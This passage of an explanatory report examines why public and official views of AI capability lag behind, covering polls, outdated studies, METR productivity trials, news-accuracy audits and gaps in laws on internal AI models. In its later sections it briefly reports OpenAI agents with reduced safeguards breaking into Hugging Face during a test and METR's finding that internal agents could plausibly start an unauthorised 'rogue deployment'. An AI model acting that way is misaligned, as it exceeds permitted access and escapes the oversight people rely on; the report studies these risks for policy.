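| Quinnipiac, same poll | 1,202 | "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" | 38% very, 35% somewhat |
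| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 | Is AI in the US developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 64% too quickly, 8% too slowly |
| Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post*, 9–13 October | 2,545 | Is AI good or bad for society? | 17% extremely bad, 2% extremely good |

None of these questions measures what people think AI can do today. A person who believes chatbots are useless could still answer that AI is bad for society, perhaps because of data centres or fake videos. Someone else could give the same answer because they think AI will soon do their job. The polls are good evidence of the public's mood, but little evidence of how outdated its picture of current AI is.

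### Whether better AI changes people's minds

An experiment could test Karpathy's argument directly by randomly assigning people to use either a free chatbot or the best available agent. Both groups would do the same tasks and answer the same questions about AI before and after. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment. The existing data come from surveys comparing people who chose to use AI often with people who chose not to.

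Gallup and Microsoft polled people in 37 countries in the largest recent survey of this kind. Gault (2026), in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, reports that frequent users generally trusted AI more and felt better about it. But Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell said the company did not know whether using AI makes people comfortable with it or people who already trust it use it more. "Trust" here meant only trust that AI gives accurate information, and the survey measured how often people used AI, not how good their model was.

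Across countries, positive feelings about AI generally rose with adoption, but the United States, Egypt and Palestine were the only three where negative feelings outweighed positive ones. Canada, Britain and the Netherlands also ranked near the top for worry. In an earlier poll, from March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured, which also does not fit the idea that familiarity reassures people.

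Evidence from AI experts, who have far more exposure to AI than the public, is also mixed. *Communications of the ACM* reports a 2025 Pew study that compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts drawn from authors and presenters at AI conferences. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, against 51% of the public. People who expect good things from AI are more likely to make a career of it, so this gap doesn't by itself show that knowing AI well makes people less afraid of it.

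Some of the people with the best access are very frightened. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's head of alignment science, who still worked there, then put the chance that AI would kill humanity within ten years at more than 10%. These few public statements are not a survey of staff, but they make it unlikely that access to stronger models pushes everyone towards the same opinion. People who use a powerful model can become convinced that AI matters and still disagree about whether to welcome it.

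### Worry among people who use weak tools

People seem to judge AI by more than their own chatbot, which would probably leave most of them unworried. Axios describes a typical manager who uses AI as a search engine and to draft emails, and who doesn't understand the hype. Yet 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival, and nearly two thirds told AP-NORC that AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

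Users of the strongest models cannot account for these majorities. Even on the generous assumption that a tenth of American adults used such models and all of them were worried about survival, at least 63% of all adults would be worried without having used one.

Much of this concern doesn't depend on what the latest model can do. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Nearly three quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. People can come to fear misuse or distrust these leaders through their experience of scams, social media or big companies in general. The question about survival also concerned future systems, and Quinnipiac asked it soon after public warnings about rogue agents. Coxon's warning alone had 142 million views on X within days. People can hear about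 AI's dangers from the news and from insiders even if their own chatbot seems harmless.

The 73% is easy to misread, though, because a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be "somewhat concerned" that AI "could potentially" threaten survival. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026, that asked a more demanding question. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction possible but did not rank AI that high.

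So few voters may have given AI priority partly because the tools they used were weak. It is hard to see AI as urgent if you know it as a tool that writes emails and sometimes makes mistakes in them. But this explanation is a guess, because voters also had prices, health care and many other issues to think about, and the poll came before the September warnings.

Many AI researchers assume that people distrust AI because they know too little about it, according to a University College London survey cited in *Communications of the ACM*. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, disagrees. She found that people had nuanced views of what AI might mean for society, and that these did not depend on technical knowledge. Pew found that nearly equal shares of experts (56%) and the public (58%) worried that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Better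 access to the newest AI is therefore unlikely to remove most of the worry. It would mainly correct people's idea of what AI can do now, which matters when they judge how soon a risk might arrive.

### Mistakes by the best models

When someone posts a chatbot's silly mistake online, a common reply is that they must have used an old or free model. That is often true, but the best models make silly mistakes too. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how often. The Google team started with widely shared posts of AI failures and wrote new questions of the same kind, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

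They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and at least three of four people got it right. They then wrote close variants, for instance with different names or a different layout. The final test has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

The team gave each question to each model six times. Ordinary accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. To measure reliability, they calculated the chance that four answers picked at random from the six would *all* be correct:

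chance of four correct = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where c is the number of correct answers out of six, and C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of them. A model with five correct answers out of six has an accuracy of 83%, but its reliability is only 5/15, or 33%. For a family of questions, the team multiplied the four results together, which gives the chance of sixteen correct answers with no mistake.

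The five best of the 18 models were 96% to 98% accurate. On average, they got all sixteen answers in a family right 85.8% of the time. If mistakes were random, a model with 97% accuracy would do this only about 61% of the time (0.97^16). The real figure is much higher, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Someone who comes across one of those questions may see the best model fail on it repeatedly and reasonably conclude that it can't do something a child can.

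Mistakes in reading pictures accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text. This matters for Karpathy's argument because a user who pays for more reasoning may still see the same visual mistakes.

The test exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, since the team selected questions that a model had already gotten wrong. Working with only pen and paper, the average person answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, and the best models were more accurate than that on a single try. The models' failures attract attention because they happen on questions that look very easy compared with the work the same models can do.

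A silly mistake still makes it more likely that the model was a weak one, though it does not prove it. The weakest model in the team's main comparison completed only 18.6% of families without error, and it made mistakes on nearly six times as many families as the top five did. A few correct answers to easy questions are also poor evidence that a model is strong, because even weaker models get many of them right on a single try.

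### Who underestimated recent progress

Forecasts give a better measure of error than opinion polls because they can be checked against what happened. Todd (2026), a writer on AI who had made forecasts of his own, scored 18 months of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and what they predicted for six months ahead usually took between six and 18 months.

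| What they forecast | Who | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most forecasters | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
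| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two tests were too low, and most people's were even lower. But most forecasters correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now, so anyone who thought in 2026 that it had barely changed the economy was right.

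Todd's account of his own errors suggests that the ranking had causes other than access to internal models, which company leaders had seen and the public mostly had not. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the fast trend and the slower one before it. He also misread how scores grow. If progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise in a test score from 2% to 4% is comparable to a rise from 10% to 20%, not from 10% to 12%. By the end of 2025 he had corrected both mistakes by reading public trends differently, without needing access to internal models, and his forecasts became more accurate.

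Other outsiders also did well with public information. Epoch AI compared forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The forecast was 20 points too low only for Cybench, a hacking test. These forecasts were easier to get right than many of Todd's because they looked less far ahead. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, also came from outside the AI companies, and by Todd's count events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed it described.

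Lack of access also makes a poor explanation for the AI researchers' error. They had published at the field's top conferences and could use any model on sale, yet their median guess about mathematics was almost three decades too late. Seeing internal models might have changed some minds, but in December 2024 no company had a model that could solve a Millennium Prize problem.

Besides seeing unreleased models, company leaders know how much computing power they are about to buy, decide what their staff work on, and gain from telling investors that progress will be fast. In a period of rapid progress, a habit of optimism would have made them look well informed even if they had never seen those models.

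## How reporting and research keep old results in circulation

People who have not used the newest AI depend on researchers and journalists to tell them what it can do. But a careful study takes months, and people may quote its result for years. The model tested is often out of date by the time the study is published, and few headlines name it.

### The age of the models in published studies

Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, measured this delay in 1,845 publications that tested language models between 2023 and November 2026. The method was to take the newest model in each publication and count the days since its release. For 545 journal articles with full dates, the count splits into two parts:

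age at publication = age at submission + time from submission to publication

Most of the delay comes before a journal receives the article, with a median of 299 days before receipt and 137 days after. The 299 days cover more than experiments and writing, because some researchers start with an old model or try another journal first. Of the articles that appeared after the developer had released a successor, 81% had also reached the journal after that release, so faster peer review would not have brought them out in time. Preprints, which researchers post online without waiting for peer review, had a median model age of 218 days, compared with about 505 for journal articles.

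The delay in medicine is growing. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, found 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, an index of medical research. Among the roughly half for which they could calculate a delay, the average time from the release of the newest named model to publication rose from about four months to about 18. Kim and colleagues, cited by Gabashvili, separately counted 5,343 medical papers and found a median delay of 14.2 months.

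Randomised trials, which use chance to decide who gets AI, usually count as the best evidence in medicine, but they also tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model that was 21 months old, compared with three months for the median preprint. In half of the trials where researchers named the model, they did not specify the version, so nobody can repeat those trials exactly.

Bin Tareaf and colleagues blame the choice of model more than the slowness of trials. In all, 62% of the trials tested a model family that its developer no longer updated, compared with 16% of preprints. When trials used a family still in development, their models were no older than those in other studies. But only 22 trials did so, and a slow trial can be mistaken for a poor choice of model. A team that started with GPT-3.5 when it was new and published three years later would also count as using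 a discontinued family.

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure how much weaker the old models are, which their age in months does not show. For 12,668 papers from medicine, law, education, programming and other fields, they compared the best model in each paper with the best one available to the public at the time of the test. In the median paper, the best model scored 10.45 points lower, a little less than one generation of models by their estimate, and the gap grew by about four points a year.

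The size of that gap is uncertain because only 18% of the papers they could read in full gave a date for the tests. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. When they assumed a full year instead, the median fell to 3.8 points, close to the 3.5 points they found among papers that gave a usable date. So the typical gap could be anywhere from about a third of a generation to most of one.

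Many authors drop the model's name when they summarise their work. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general, and that the share is rising. In their invented example, researchers test GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, in a clinical study without reasoning or web search. The researchers conclude in the abstract that language models fail at diagnosis, and a newspaper reports that AI fails at diagnosis. A journalist who reads only the abstract cannot tell which model was tested or how.

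They also checked whether papers with negative conclusions tended to use older models, as a defender of AI might suspect, and found no clear link. Research lags behind the technology, but critics don't seem to be choosing weak models to get the answer they want.

### The programmers who were slower with AI

The best-known finding about AI and programming comes from a trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported the result in July, within weeks of the last test. The trial recruited 16 programmers with an average of five years' experience on large open-source projects. They listed 246 real tasks they wanted to do on these projects, which took about two hours on average, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When the programmers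 could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time.

The researchers defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

so a negative number means that AI saved time. The result was +19%. A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%.

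Becker and colleagues warned that the result did not show that AI was useless elsewhere, and that later models might well speed up the same people. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published the results the following February (METR 2026).

| Programmers | Tools | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original 16 | Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
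| Ten of the original 16 | Late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits | Late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

For the returning programmers, the 100-minute job now took about 82 minutes with AI. But both new intervals include zero, so the numbers alone do not rule out that AI made no difference.

METR believes the true saving was larger, because the people who gained most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some refused to join a study that would make them do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably deterred more people. And programmers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to record how long each task took. METR called the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change and began redesigning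 the experiment. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further and describes the new data as a sign of "material acceleration".

People have since misread the follow-up in both directions. Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warned about posts that presented it as proof of an 18% boost. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, makes the opposite mistake by describing the estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged". This may be because METR wrote of "a speedup of -18%", which looks like a slowdown of almost the same size as the one in the first study, although the minus sign in METR's formula means time saved.

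The review appeared in August 2026, 14 months after the first trial ended, and AI had become much better at software tasks in that time.

The 19% figure also survives because no later study of the same quality has replaced it. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI. METR is wary of such answers because its own trial showed how badly programmers judge their speed. Its staff also gave lower estimates than any other group. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce that AI had more than doubled their research output, but others at METR disagree. Better AI has made the original experiment very hard to repeat, so people must choose between an old number from a strong experiment and newer numbers from weaker methods.

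### Chatbots and the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a study with the BBC on how well AI assistants answer questions about the news. Twenty-two public broadcasters put 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages between 24 May and 10 June 2025. Journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them.

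The EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45% of the assistants' answers had at least one significant problem. The most common were sourcing problems, such as links that did not support the claims beside them, which affected 31% of answers. Significant errors of fact or quotation affected 20%, and 14% lacked important context. Three of the assistants named Pope Francis as the current pope weeks after his death.

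Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources, compared with 30% to 37% for the other three. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%.

ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had first released a year earlier, and Gemini's ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity gave free users no choice of model. The broadcasters picked free versions to test what most people use. That was sensible, but the results cover only free products in mid-2025 and don't show how well the best models of the time would have done.

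EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), put the rate of misrepresentation at 45%, and Reuters (2025) reported that assistants misrepresent the news in nearly half their responses. Both descriptions are too broad, because the 45% includes answers whose only significant fault was a missing or unsuitable source. Such an answer is hard to check but may describe the news correctly.

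The press release came out on 22 October, more than four months after the last test. By then OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with a basic version of GPT-5 for free users. Ten months after the tests, in April 2026, Çıtak (2026) presented the findings on the technology site Dataconomy as "new research". Thirteen months after the tests, the EBU called for enforceable rules for AI companies at a side event of a United Nations meeting in Geneva. Advanced Television's report of the event, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), cites the 45% again and dates the study to October 2025, so a delegate who read it would have thought the figure was nine months old rather than thirteen.

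According to DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. The closest thing to a repeat is a comparison with an earlier BBC study that tested the same four assistants in December 2024. In the BBC's own set of answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% in about six months.

The true improvement could be larger or smaller than that. The BBC used paid versions of three of the assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, which would hide some of the progress. But the second round had fewer questions about fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants, and this would exaggerate the progress. A drop of 14 points in half a year is still a good reason not to quote a 2025 figure as if it described assistants in mid-2026.

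### The launch of GPT-5

Officials can also draw the wrong conclusion from a product on its launch day. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many users were disappointed, partly because of a fault in the software that decided how much reasoning each question needed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the fault had made GPT-5 seem much less intelligent for part of the first day.

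Two days after GPT-5 launched, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that the leading models had similar scores and that no company was using self-improving AI to pull away from the rest. Other commentators went further and took GPT-5 as a sign that progress was slowing.

OpenAI already had a model better at mathematics than GPT-5. On 19 July it had announced that an experimental model reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. The model solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, without tools or the internet. OpenAI did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for many months. Sacks and the commentators could have read about this model but couldn't try it, whereas hundreds of millions of people could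 try GPT-5 and share its mistakes.

The olympiad result supports Sacks's point that no company was far ahead, since Google DeepMind announced the same score two days after OpenAI. But the result counts against the idea of a slowdown, though only in mathematics.

METR's public time horizons provided a broader check. METR put GPT-5 at about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released in April. That increase is roughly consistent with a doubling every seven months, so progress on software tasks had continued at its usual pace. GPT-5 looked like a small step partly because OpenAI had released o3 and other strong models since GPT-4. The name suggested a whole generation of progress, but a user who moved from o3 saw four months of it.

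It is hard to know how much GPT-5's launch affected policy. Sacks already opposed strict regulation, so the launch may have given him a new argument without changing his mind. But the belief in a slowdown looked weaker by September 2026, 13 months after the launch, when AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics.

### When an old result still holds

An old study remains valid for what it measured. METR's estimate for 16 programmers with early-2025 tools is as good now as when METR published it. The mistake is to turn it into a claim that AI slows programmers down, without mentioning the date or the tools. Gringras and Salahshoor add that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". They did not rerun any old studies on newer models, so their work does not show how many of the conclusions would change.

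Late evidence may also be better than none. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the law professor Julia Powles argues that society needs peer-reviewed studies because the only other checks on AI systems are inside the companies that build them. A 20-month-old trial by independent doctors can still reveal a danger that a developer's own tests missed, and people can then ask the developer whether its current model has the same fault.

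Some faults do last from one model to the next. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes newer tests, published by August 2026, in which chatbots could get the facts right but still failed on context and judgement. Some of their answers subtly supported conspiracy theories.

Progress was uneven between the two rounds of BBC tests. The share of answers with significant trouble separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. The share of Gemini's answers with significant factual errors fell from 46% to 25%, but ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy. An update can also introduce a fault. The assistants refused to answer 3% of questions in the first BBC round and 0.5% in the larger study that followed. The EBU and BBC cite the monitoring company NewsGuard, which thought that chatbots repeated more false claims about the news because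 they had stopped declining to answer.

### Telling a dated finding from a durable one

The date of the test is the one that matters, and it is usually in the methods section if the paper gives it at all. *Performance Evaluation and Implications of Large Language Models in Radiology Board Exams* reports using model versions from late November and early December 2023 and lists publication delay among its limitations. When a journal article gives no test date, a reader can start from Gabashvili's median and assume that the newest model it tested was already about 17 months old at publication.

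A reader can then ask what the result depends on. An exam score depends almost entirely on the model, so it may be out of date within months. A finding about how people behave will probably last longer. The programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. A better model might actually save them time, but there is no obvious reason it would make people better at judging how AI affects their speed.

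Many results depend on both the model and the user. Axios describes an Oxford study in which AI often gave wrong health advice, mostly because of how people asked their questions. The journalist Kevin Roose objected that the participants had used only GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which were all old by the time the study came out. People probably still ask about their symptoms in much the same way. But a newer model may be better at asking for details they leave out, so only a new test could settle whether the finding still holds.

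The best evidence that a finding is durable is a similar result when the test is repeated on several generations of models, but few researchers have done this. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first in a series of reports by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, on its own benchmark of AI chatbots. Later reports could provide that kind of comparison for news and public information. In the meantime, a journalist can quote an old figure accurately by stating when the test was done and what it covered, for example, "In mid-2025, 45% of answers from four free AI assistants had a significant problem."

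## What regulators need to know and what the law lets them see

Readers who doubt an old study can look up which model the researchers tested, but regulators have no such record for a model still inside a company. They learn mostly what the law obliges the company to report. Some people think this limit hardly matters, because a model that few people use cannot have done much to society yet.

### The case for regulating what people use

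Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, have made the best-known argument of this kind. Their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society slowly as people found uses for them. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later reply to a critic also published by the institute, lists some of the "speed limits" that delay a new ability's economic effects: somebody has to build a product, organisations have to change how they work, and regulation takes time to navigate. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformative effects to unfold "over decades". If so, regulators should spend their time on the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use.

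Recent history gives some support to the argument about slow adoption, because AI's rapid progress had had no large effect on employment by 2026. But that argument concerns jobs and the economy. Narayanan and Kapoor argue separately that resilience (many defences spread across society) is a better answer to misuse than keeping dangerous abilities out of the wrong hands, which they call brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal where law professors discuss recent scholarship, they oppose only safety laws they see as overly aggressive, such as the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. They also want governments to make reducing uncertainty a major goal of policy. A duty to tell a regulator what an internal model can do would serve that goal without restricting the model.

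The speed limits are also weakest inside the AI companies, because a developer that uses its own model for research needs no finished product and no customers. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, cites Anthropic's figure that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Hobbhahn runs Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their users. The percentage depends on what Anthropic counts as "leading", but the increase is very fast even if the definition is generous.

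A model can also harm people who have never used it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during an internal OpenAI test. The models involved included an unreleased one that OpenAI described as "even more capable", according to the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*.

### Matching each duty to a model

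Which model officials need to understand depends on their duties, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about some duties and wrong about others.

| Government's task | Models that matter most | What officials need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection and rules for schools | Widely used models, including free ones | What each access tier provides and how the models fail in ordinary use |
| Cyber defence | Models in restricted release | What flaws the models can find and how soon attackers will have something similar |
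| Oversight of AI that speeds up AI research | Internal models | How much of the research AI does, how fast the models improve and what has gone wrong |

A school authority that wrote its rules after seeing a demonstration of GPT-6 Astra would be planning for the wrong product. In October 2026, pupils on ChatGPT's free plan had GPT-6 Luna, which officials could have tried for free.

Free chatbots give someone who defends a hospital's computers a poor idea of what the newest AI can do. Anthropic's Mythos reportedly found thousands of software flaws by itself across the major operating systems. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the restricted release of Mythos in April 2026 led the White House to consider government review of models before release, for the first time under President Trump's current administration. The order that followed in June made such reviews voluntary. On 12 June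 the government barred people who were not US citizens from using Mythos and Fable. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, so defenders have roughly that long to prepare before anyone can download a similar model.

The AI that a law covers can change before the law comes into force. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its law on frontier AI, in June 2025. The governor signed it that December, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 18 months after the vote. If a rule on school chatbots took as long, free models might be better than today's best internal model by the time it applied. Someone who drafts such a rule therefore also needs to know about the best internal models, to forecast what pupils will have.

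### What officials use themselves

Officials can learn a lot about popular models by using them, though their employers' security rules sometimes delay this. In June 2023 the US House of Representatives limited its staff to one chatbot, the paid version of ChatGPT, and only for research and evaluation. In March 2024 it banned Microsoft's Copilot, one of the most common office products, for fear that House data would leak to unapproved cloud services. In September 2025, about 18 months after the ban, it announced a plan to give staff Copilot.

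The staff could still use ChatGPT for some work, and whatever they liked on their own phones, so they weren't necessarily 18 months behind. Nobody seems to have published a survey of which models legislators use. Old tools plausibly lead legislators to underestimate AI, but there is little direct evidence.

More is known about who briefs them. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* describes a one-hour briefing planned for 16 September 2026 with the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Two weeks later, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on AI agents. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined an invitation.

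The senators instead heard from outsiders such as Hobbhahn and METR's president, Chris Painter. In his written statement, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), Painter called it critical for policymakers to have "reliable, factual information" about what people have observed AI systems do. In the first half of 2026, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", running without anyone's knowledge or permission. But METR saw this material because the companies agreed to show it, so a senator who relies on such a witness still depends on the companies' consent.

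### When an internal model comes under the law

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how far the law can replace that consent. It compares the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice for general-purpose models, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed US federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), as they stood in January 2026.

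Staff who work with an internal model may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it change code or start training runs. OpenAI said, for example, that the models in the Hugging Face incident had reduced safeguards and that an internal research prototype was mainly responsible, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*.

Kwon and Casper trace many of the gaps in these laws to product regulation, in which a company finishes a product, puts it on the market and then has duties towards its buyers. But a company may use an internal model for years of important work without putting it on the market.

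The EU AI Act does not make clear whether it covers models that a company uses only internally, as Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*. The argument that it does depends on two passages. Under Article 3(11), a company can put an AI system into service by supplying it "for own use", which brings the system under the Act. The Act's separate duties for models start when a developer places a model on the market, but Recital 97, an explanatory passage, treats a model as on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. An internal model connected to the company's code and tools would usually meet this test.

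A company could reply in several ways. Article 2(6) exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper don't think this exemption covers work on the company's next commercial model, but the company could argue that it does. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a system goes into service, so the company could also say that it is still testing. Finally, the favourable reading covers only internal use in the EU, and many of the leading companies' researchers work in the United States.

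California and New York mention internal use in their laws. Both states define deployment as giving a third party access to a model, so a company must publish a transparency report only when it releases a model. But large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. They must review those assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".

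Neither law defines "extensively". OpenAI's staff used Astra for everyday work weeks before its launch, which probably counts. A company where ten researchers direct thousands of agents around the clock would be a harder case, because few people use the model but it does a great deal of work. If the company decided that this was still development, an official would have no legal definition to use in disputing that.

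Most companies fall below the thresholds in New York's AI safety law. According to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026), the law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a large developer as one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish transparency reports and report serious incidents.

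The federal bill, AIREA, would oblige every developer of an advanced system to give the Department of Energy its code, training data and model weights on request. The penalty is narrower than this duty. The bill would prohibit a developer from deploying a system without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so a developer that kept its best model to itself could ignore the department without breaking that prohibition. Congress has not passed the bill, which will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

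| Rules | When they cover an internal model | Routine reports | Deadline for incidents | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably once the company puts a system containing it into service in the EU | No fixed interval; an update after a "material" change | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Model duties apply since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | When a large developer uses it "extensively" | Confidential summary every three months | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force since January 2026 |
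| New York RAISE Act | Same wording as California, for models with a link to New York | Confidential summary every three months | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| AIREA (federal bill) | On request, but with no penalty unless the company releases the model | Annual updates from the department to Congress | None described by Kwon and Casper | Not passed |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists California, New York and Illinois as states with frontier AI laws. Illinois has joined the other two since January. Its law, SB 315, takes effect in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

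### Models that change between reports

A public model has a name and a release date, so a regulator can ask for an assessment before it goes on sale. But engineers can alter an internal model every day. Kwon and Casper imagine an internal model that a company assesses in January, then trains further on its own code and connects to new tools in February. By March, the model may be able to do things that nobody tested for in January, although each change was small.

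Under the American state laws, such a model would appear in the next quarterly summary. At the pace METR found at Anthropic, 29 index points a year, a company's models gain about 7 points in a quarter. The average gap between Anthropic's internal and public models was only about 5. So towards the end of a quarter, an official who had only the last summary could know less about what current AI can do than a customer using the newest public model.

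Companies must also publish their own criteria for when they have changed a model enough to require a new disclosure. The EU's Code goes further by listing events that should lead to a new assessment, including giving the model access to more tools or more computing power for each answer. But the provider still decides whether it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the change has materially weakened its earlier safety case. A company could honestly judge each of twenty small changes immaterial and miss their combined effect.

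Kwon and Casper consider two ways to set the starting point. A law could apply whenever a model does important work or has access to sensitive systems, however the company describes that work. This would target the right models, but regulators would struggle to check the company's description. Or a law could apply once running a model had used a fixed amount of computing power. That is easier to verify and harder to evade, but a model that sorted millions of harmless documents might exceed the limit while a more dangerous one stayed below it. The second approach would at least settle the case of the ten researchers and their thousands of agents.

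### Who may read the reports

A government that doesn't know a model exists can hardly ask for its test results. Kwon and Casper call this problem circular because regulators need information to establish that the law applies, but often have no right to it until the law applies. Even AIREA's power to demand model weights would be useless unless the department knew which company to ask.

New York partly solves this with registration. Large developers must identify themselves to the state and renew their entry every two years. The state opened the registration website on 10 November 2026. Officials will be able to use the register to see which companies to watch, but not which internal models those companies have. California has no such register, but it protects employees who report dangers and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report concerns. New York's act has no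 equivalent protection.

Both states require companies to file confidential summaries of their risk assessments. Regulators don't automatically receive the test data, the methods or the records of what went wrong, and neither law gives them an independent way to check what the company writes. Even an accurate summary could leave out the number an official most needs. The difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report shows how much can depend on wording.

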